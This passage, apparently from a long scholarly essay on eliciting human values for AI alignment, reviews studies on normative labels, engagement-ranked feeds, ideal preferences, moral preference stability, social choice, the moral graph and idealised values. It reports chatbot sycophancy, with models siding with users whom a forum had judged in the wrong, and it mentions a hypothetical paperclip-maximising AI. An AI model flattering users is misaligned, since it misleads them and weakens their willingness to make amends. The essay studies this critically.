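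The two methods should logically give the same results, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could produce the 3.5% at the researchers' 5% significance threshold, so the evidence about comments comes from the average over all 2,000. The differences were generally larger for items that people found hard to classify. The two groups differed significantly on 63% of the meals for which at least a fifth of the descriptive group disagreed with the rest.

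One possible explanation is that three questions give people three chances to say yes by mistake. If someone wrongly reports each feature 10% of the time, 27% of acceptable dogs will seem to break the rule. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the normative group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Explaining the purpose of the question did not help much either. A third group knew, for instance, that the researchers were interested in dogs suited to small indoor spaces, and its answers still differed from the normative group's.

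Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rule could make someone lose a pet, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes it. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the participants' judgements put no real dog at risk.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements about new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people did not. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by 2.1%, although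 results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

Calling this a loss of accuracy assumes that the direct judgements are correct. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the decisions people would make, but a landlord who wants strict enforcement might think the normative group was too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of applying a rule is better. Neither group said whether the rule was a good one. Someone can think a ban on large dogs is absurd and still say that a Great Dane breaks it, just as Foot's club secretary can apply a rule of etiquette that has no special authority.

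### What people respond to and what they want to see

Social media companies collect far more data from behaviour than from questions. Their ranking algorithms mostly predict whether a user will like a post, reply to it or linger on it, and treat these responses as signs that she wants to see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what such an algorithm shows users with what users say they want. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

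Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent tweets (0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Milli and colleagues also report that the algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. So people can spend more time reading when an algorithm chooses their tweets, even though they would rather not see the political tweets it chooses.

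The researchers also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Each simulated timeline drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected, so a real one might turn out differently. Wanting to see a tweet is still an inclination, though, and a user who says she doesn't want her political opponents' tweets may think she ought to listen to them.

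Algorithms sometimes count a response as nearly the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose Ben sees a post arguing that finders are keepers and replies that this is theft. If the algorithm counts his reply as a sign of interest, it will show him more posts like that one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some evidence of this on X (formerly Twitter). They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared how each person ranked the values with how often posts expressing them appeared.

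The average correlation between users' values and the posts of accounts they followed was 0.30, but the correlation with the values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies followed their values much less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not match theirs. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

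Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This would explain the results, but they didn't test it experimentally, and their data on individual responses included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, with very few replies among them. Ben's case still shows the general difficulty. An algorithm that counts his reply as approval pairs his behaviour with the wrong planner, and collecting more of his replies won't correct the mistake.

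### What people ideally want

Researchers can also ask people what they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. For each article, participants said how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained one recommendation system on the answers to each question. The system trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article with tips on personal finance, and the other was more likely to recommend one about a paternity scandal.

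In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts, and most then received a recommendation from one of the two systems. The comparison below covers the 2,504 participants for whom the systems would have recommended different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

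| | Recommendation from actual preferences | Recommendation from ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. So a company would prefer the ideal recommendations if it trained its system on whether people felt better off, but the other system if it trained on clicks.

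These were single recommendations, and nobody had to pay or come back. Participants may also have said they felt better off after reading about personal finance because this is what sensible people say, which could also have influenced their answers about what they ideally wanted. But that would not easily explain why they were less likely to choose the article and admitted to enjoying it less.

Khambatta and colleagues use "ideal preference" to mean a preference that a person wants to have. This is close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, which need not reflect a moral view. A woman might ideally want to read about her pension without thinking she has a duty to, and an ambitious man might wish he cared less about his colleagues. Asking people about their ideal preferences can help a system distinguish temptation from what they want on reflection, but it does not show whether they think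 they ought to act on those preferences.

### Why people prefer flattering answers

People who ask for advice about their own conduct have a reason to prefer one answer to another. Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

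The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved of their actions or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much approval changed responses on seven-point scales, compared with criticism.

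| | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

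These participants were rating the quality of the replies, and they often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair. They also trusted its integrity more. So asking people about quality rather than enjoyment does not by itself prevent them from rewarding flattery, because someone who thinks she was right will also think a reply agreeing with her is accurate. The second experiment told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. This did not significantly change the effect on their judgement of the dispute.

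It is less clear how much of the effect came from flattery. In the third experiment of their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, partly because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare approval with condemnation, and condemnation may have made some people feel guiltier than they should. This matters most in the third experiment, where the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and had no independent verdict on them, so some participants who preferred the approving chatbot may have been right.

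No participant compared an approving reply with a critical one either, so we cannot calculate from these ratings how often people would choose flattery from a pair. But the direction of the result is worrying for anyone who trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. If Ana rates the advice she receives about the wallet, the 200 dollars give her a reason to prefer answer a. Rawls would have excluded her judgement because of that, whereas a rater who has never met her or the owner has nothing to gain.

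### When the same people give different moral answers

Researchers can directly ask people with nothing at stake what ought to be done. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one comparison, both patients would live 25 more years with the transplant. Patient A works 10 hours a week, supports three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year.

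According to Keswani and colleagues, participants answered 60 such questions a day for ten days, with six repeated every day. On some of the repeated questions, participants departed from their own most common answer 10% to 18% of the time. Someone who does this at random 15% of the time will give different answers on two given days about a quarter of the time. Participants were less consistent about pairs they found difficult. The importance that many of them seemed to attach to each feature also changed between sessions.

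A fitted score can hide why someone's answers are inconsistent. Suppose a woman chooses patient A on eight days out of ten. She may be torn between the patients and decide slightly differently each day. Or she may choose B on the first two days, realise that she has been ignoring how long people wait, and choose A from then on. A program that ignores the order of her answers will give A the same advantage, about 1.4, in both cases. But in the second case, her later answers are her considered judgement and the first two are mistakes she has corrected. Reflective equilibrium depends on people being able to change their minds like this, so we should not treat all inconsistency as noise.

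The form of the score can also be wrong. Most programs for learning moral preferences give each feature a weight and add the weights up. Suppose someone thinks that dependents should count when patients are young but not when they are old. An additive score gives dependents the same weight at every age, so the program must predict that they matter just as much in a choice between two old patients as in a choice between two young ones. To represent this person's view, the researchers would have to think of including a separate term for the combination of age and dependents. They might also leave out a feature that people care about.

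These problems can be worse when researchers save time by using active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, usually one whose answer it cannot yet predict. If her answers show that she favours patients who have waited longer, the next question might be how she weighs waiting time against years of life. This works well if her earlier answers are reliable. But if she has since changed her mind, the program has chosen its questions to fit a view she no longer holds.

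Keswani and colleagues tested this on simulated people, asking each up to 50 questions. They compared two kinds of active learning with choosing questions at random. When a person's values changed partway through and there were five features, the better kind of active learning often recovered and went on to do better than random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both kinds often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the program's additive score was a poor model of how the person decided.

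Active learning tends to select close comparisons, which are probably the ones people find difficult and answer least consistently. In the simulations, the better kind of active learning still did well when people made more errors on close comparisons, but it mostly lost its advantage when the weights varied randomly from question to question. The simulations cannot show which pattern is more common in real people, though the changes between the kidney sessions suggest that real people's weights may vary in this way.

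### What each kind of answer can support

| What people do or say | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They click, reply or keep reading | Predictions of what will hold their attention | Whether they enjoy it, object to it or wish they could stop |
| They say which answer they prefer | Predictions of which answers will satisfy similar people | Whether the answer is true or good advice |
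| They say what they would ideally want | A distinction between their temptations and their aims | Whether they think they have a duty to pursue those aims |
| They say that a feature is present | A description of the item | Whether they would say that it breaks a rule |
| They say that a rule has been broken | Predictions of how people will apply the rule | Whether they think the rule is a good one |
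| They say what ought to be done | An estimate of their moral judgement at the time | Whether they would say the same tomorrow, act on it themselves, or be right |

Direct questions about what ought to be done are therefore the best of these sources for learning people's moral judgements, although answers about imaginary cases may not predict how people behave in real ones. But even with disinterested and consistent raters, a Bradley-Terry score measures how often they agree, not how important the question is. Suppose 95% of raters think a polite refusal is slightly better than a rude one, and 60% think patient A should get the kidney. The score differences are about 2.9 for politeness and 0.4 for the kidney. A system that used these differences as moral weights would give politeness about seven times as much weight as the choice of who gets the kidney.

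Raters can agree with each other, and give the same answers over time, and still be wrong. If Huckleberry Finn's neighbours had rated two pieces of advice about Jim, who had escaped from slavery, nearly all of them would have chosen the one that told Huck to turn him in, and they would probably have chosen it every day for ten days.

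## Methods that ask people what they ought to value

Developers who want an AI system to act well could ask people directly what it ought to do. They would still have to decide how to combine the answers, whether to correct any of them, and whether the system should follow people's moral judgements rather than their wishes or interests.

### Six things a system could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. Suppose Ana hands the wallet to a household robot.

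| Target | The robot returns the wallet if |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Ana tells it to |
| Expressed intentions | that is what she means it to do |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows that she prefers returning wallets |
| Informed preferences | she would want it to if she were rational and informed |
| Interests | returning it is objectively best for her |
| Values | it morally ought to, as Ana or her society defines this |

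Suppose everyone in Ana's town thinks that finders ought to return wallets, but nobody wants to and nobody tells a robot to do it. Only a robot that follows values is sure to register this obligation. One that follows informed preferences would register it only if more information made people want to return wallets, and Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view, a fully informed person can still have any aim. Following interests doesn't help either, because stealing may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to steal. Adding up everyone's interests leaves a similar problem, because punishing an innocent person to prevent violence might benefit a society and still be wrong.

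*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to guide an AI system, partly because preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Sen illustrates adaptive preferences with someone who has had so few opportunities that she no longer hopes for much. A system that followed her choices would give her less than she is entitled to.

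Following values also has a limit, because if nobody in the town thought that finders ought to return wallets, the robot would not detect that obligation. Gabriel accepts that in practice AI would have to follow "some set of beliefs about value, not ... value itself". He thinks this may still be worth doing, because shared moral beliefs help communities to cooperate and would exclude many malicious goals. Since reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles, not to identify the true moral theory.

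### Agreeing on standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles instead of anyone's preferences. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate until they agreed on how something in that role should behave. Each kind of system would have its own standard. A general assistant, for example, would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

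Such an agreement can include obligations that nobody wants to fulfil. Each person in Ana's town might like to keep the wallets she finds but get back the ones she loses. The others won't accept a rule that exempts only her, so they may all agree that robots should return wallets.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that developers confuse judgements about whether an answer meets a particular norm, such as honesty, with overall preferences.

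They present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Much depends on how people reach the agreement, since those with more power may get better terms and somebody has to decide who has a stake. A standard for assistants also doesn't necessarily settle what the user ought to do. For example, an assistant might have a duty to keep Ana's secret even though she has a duty to return the wallet.

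If people cannot all agree, someone has to choose how to combine their views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Suppose the voters are choosing what an assistant should do when it learns that its user has kept a wallet.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
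|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay silent | Urge her to return it | Tell the owner |
| 4 | Stay silent | Tell the owner | Urge her to return it |
| 9 | Urge her to return it | Tell the owner | Stay silent |
| 4 | Tell the owner | Stay silent | Urge her to return it |
| 2 | Tell the owner | Urge her to return it | Stay silent |

If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, telling the owner wins with 25 points, against 24 for urging her and 20 for silence. In a runoff, telling the owner drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and silence then beats urging her by 12 to 11.

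A third method compares the options in pairs. Silence beats urging her by 12 to 11, urging her beats telling the owner by 13 to 10, and telling the owner beats silence by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the method discards the narrowest one, and urging her wins. Each option therefore wins under one of the methods, although the 23 rankings stay the same. Choosing between the methods requires a view about which is fairest, which we can't get from the rankings.

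### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think that people who vote on principles tend to approve vague ones, such as that an AI should always do the right thing. Their own method produces a moral graph, a network in which each link means people think one value is wiser than another in a certain kind of situation.

Five hundred Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and politics, took part in a trial of the method. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The method then had six steps.

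1. A chatbot asked the participant what a good answer should take into account, and about choices in her own life that involved the same concern.
2. It wrote a card listing what she pays attention to in such choices, leaving out anything that was only a means to something else. She could ask for changes.
3. A program merged cards that expressed the same value.
4. The language model GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
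5. When a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one.
6. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, selected the leading values for each situation.

One value is wiser than another, in their sense, if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. For instance, participants thought that a person who moves from instilling discipline in children to igniting their curiosity has become wiser, because both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better.

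PageRank counts indirect support as well as direct support. Suppose three values each link to value A, and A links to value D. In the usual version of the algorithm, each value starts with the same amount, say 1, and passes on 85% of its total. A therefore gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. D ranks first even though it has only one incoming link and A has three.

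PageRank passes support from a value to those judged wiser, which can help a value that comes from people with relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. However, if participants were wrong to think value D wiser than value A, that single link would still give D most of the support A had earned.

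The final graph had 85 values, 100 links and only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair. This acceptance of the process is impressive for questions as divisive as abortion, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise.

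The agreement about wisdom is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and say they would need more work to find out how much. One test would be to write a story for the opposite change and see whether participants approve of that too.

### Changing people's answers

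One participant said that the girl must not have an abortion because it would be murder. This was a claim about what the girl ought to do, whatever the girl wanted. The chatbot asked about the participant's own decisions, and she described how she had once thought she was pregnant and how the Bible guides her now. It then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values, and she finally accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians".

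Klingefjord and colleagues use this interview to show how their method finds the values that motivate slogans. But the method also left out the obligation she had stated. Her card does not say that abortion is wrong, and it could lead ChatGPT to help a user get an abortion if the user's religion permits it. Even if she was mistaken about abortion, the card doesn't record her judgement. An abolitionist who said that slavery was a sin could have ended up with the same card.

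The chatbot was following its instructions. When a participant states a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to make possible. This question is useful for a rule against running near a swimming pool. But someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save five others, need not think that this rule is meant to make anything else possible.

Conitzer and colleagues ask more generally whether researchers should correct people's answers for known biases. They wonder whether the "true" values behind the answers correspond to anything real, whether correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could use it to discard inconvenient answers. They leave these questions open, but the abortion interview suggests the worry about losing information is justified. They also mention research in which people became indecisive about who should get a kidney. A program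 that treats this indecision as noise would miss the judgement that neither patient has a better claim.

Leaving every answer as it is would also be unsafe, because people may answer strategically. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the other two to give it 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5. If she says 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. A developer can prevent this by using the median, which is 6 in both cases. But the median does not protect against conformity, because if most raters give the answer their neighbours expect, the median will be that answer.

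Hypocrisy is a smaller problem for these methods than insincerity. Someone who takes the better task for herself and then admits that this was wrong has still told us what she thinks she ought to have done. Someone who professes a standard she doesn't hold misleads the developer. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to make this harder by asking about choices people have actually made. In their trial, participants whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented by their values as other participants did. That shows they were satisfied with the result, but not that they were sincere, and the researchers say that malicious participants would require other safeguards.

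### What people would want under better conditions

A system could also try to work out what people would want if they were better placed to judge. Gabriel's informed preferences are a modest version of this idea. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version, coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes that converged. Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is unclear how a system should do this, and that people could not easily check the system's target.

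Some corrections are easy to justify. If Ana wants to post the wallet to its owner but has the wrong address, she would want to know the right one. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that the important cases are harder to justify. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If her ideal self has read the novel, that self is an egoist. Whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt her is a question about values, which more information about the novel cannot answer.

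If each person chooses how to idealise herself, her wishes may conflict. Ana may wish that she were more compassionate and also that she worried less about other people's money, and she could be mistaken in either wish. Asking which procedure her ideal self would choose doesn't help, because we would need a procedure to find that self. It also isn't enough that the person a procedure produces approves of it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be very glad of the brainwashing.

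Realists can explain why some conditions for judging are better than others. The ideal judge of the time is the person who gets it right, and good conditions are those that help her do so. Enoch argued in 2005 that people who think things are valuable because our ideal selves would value them cannot give this explanation, since on their view there is nothing independent to get right. But even a realist will have to rely on some of her moral judgements to find out which conditions help.

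Carlsmith thinks imagining better-informed versions of ourselves can still be useful. If they disagree about a great deal but all reject torturing cats, we have good reason to think that torturing cats would be a mistake by our own standards. Where they disagree, he thinks we have to decide which to listen to, and that this partly creates our values rather than discovering them.

His essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. More knowledge and clearer thinking might only make it better at making them. If what it should do depends on its idealised concerns, it makes no mistake when it destroys a city for the metal. Anyone who thinks it still ought not to do this believes in an obligation that we would never find by extrapolating its wishes.

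### Reflective equilibrium in training

Some recent proposals apply reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles, to language models. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares considered judgements to preference data, model answers and people's feedback. It compares the principles to a constitution, which is a written list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow, and the adjustment between judgements and principles to repeated rounds of training and revision.

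The comparison is useful partly because it shows where current practice falls short. According to the paper, some developers treat their principles as fixed, so a conflict can never count against a principle. Preference data are also a poor match for considered judgements, because people may often have chosen the more flattering answer.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason from written principles. The trained models were better at following principles they had not seen in training, so a developer can change a principle and see the results without retraining the model. The model's written reasoning may also help people see which principles influenced an answer. This speeds up the search for cases where a principle has unacceptable results, but people still have to judge which results are unacceptable.

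*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects reflective equilibrium with methods that improve a language model by making its answers more coherent, and reports that greater coherence goes with greater accuracy and truthfulness. If that were also true of moral questions, it would be a good reply to Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, so Cummins's calibration problem applies to models too. Coherence may improve a model's answers about history only because most of them were already right.

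AI developers have published statements about how their models should reason. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in the light of each other, though it gives no formula for weighing intuitions. It also asks Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones, to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them.

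These passages about users mostly concern what is good for the person asking. A chatbot could follow them perfectly and still have to decide how much the wallet's owner matters when Ana asks for advice.

### What would count as success

Suppose a system has perfectly recorded what everyone in Ana's town thinks people ought to do. Everyone answered sincerely and agrees that the record is accurate. The record includes the judgement that there is nothing wrong with keeping hens in tiny cages.

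A realist would say the system has succeeded only if the judgements are true. The town's agreement is weak evidence that they are if people benefit from cheap eggs or learned their opinions from one another. If keeping hens in tiny cages is wrong whatever anyone thinks, but the town accepts it, a system that follows the record will make the same mistake.

Expressivists need not be satisfied with a record just because it is accurate, even though they do not think there is an independent moral fact that it could fail to match. An expressivist who opposes the cages will say that the town is wrong and that the system shouldn't follow it, and in saying so she expresses her opposition. She and the realist may agree about which systems act well while disagreeing about what they are doing when they say so.

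Some constructivists hold that the right kind of agreement is part of what makes a principle correct. They would therefore ask whether the townspeople reached their view on suitable terms, and whether anyone should have represented the hens' interests.

Error theorists think no method can discover what people objectively ought to do, because there is nothing to discover. They think the record can be accurate only about people's psychology. They may still want machines to follow it, for instance because, as Gabriel suggests, shared norms help people cooperate. But if Gabriel means his demand for a fair way of choosing principles to be objectively binding, they will think he is wrong about that too.

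Anthropic's constitution leaves the dispute open. It uses words such as "good" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. People talk about ethics this way all the time. The dispute is harder to leave open if a model that has reasoned carefully about the hens concludes that the whole town is wrong, and its developers have to decide whether that conclusion is a discovery or a fault.
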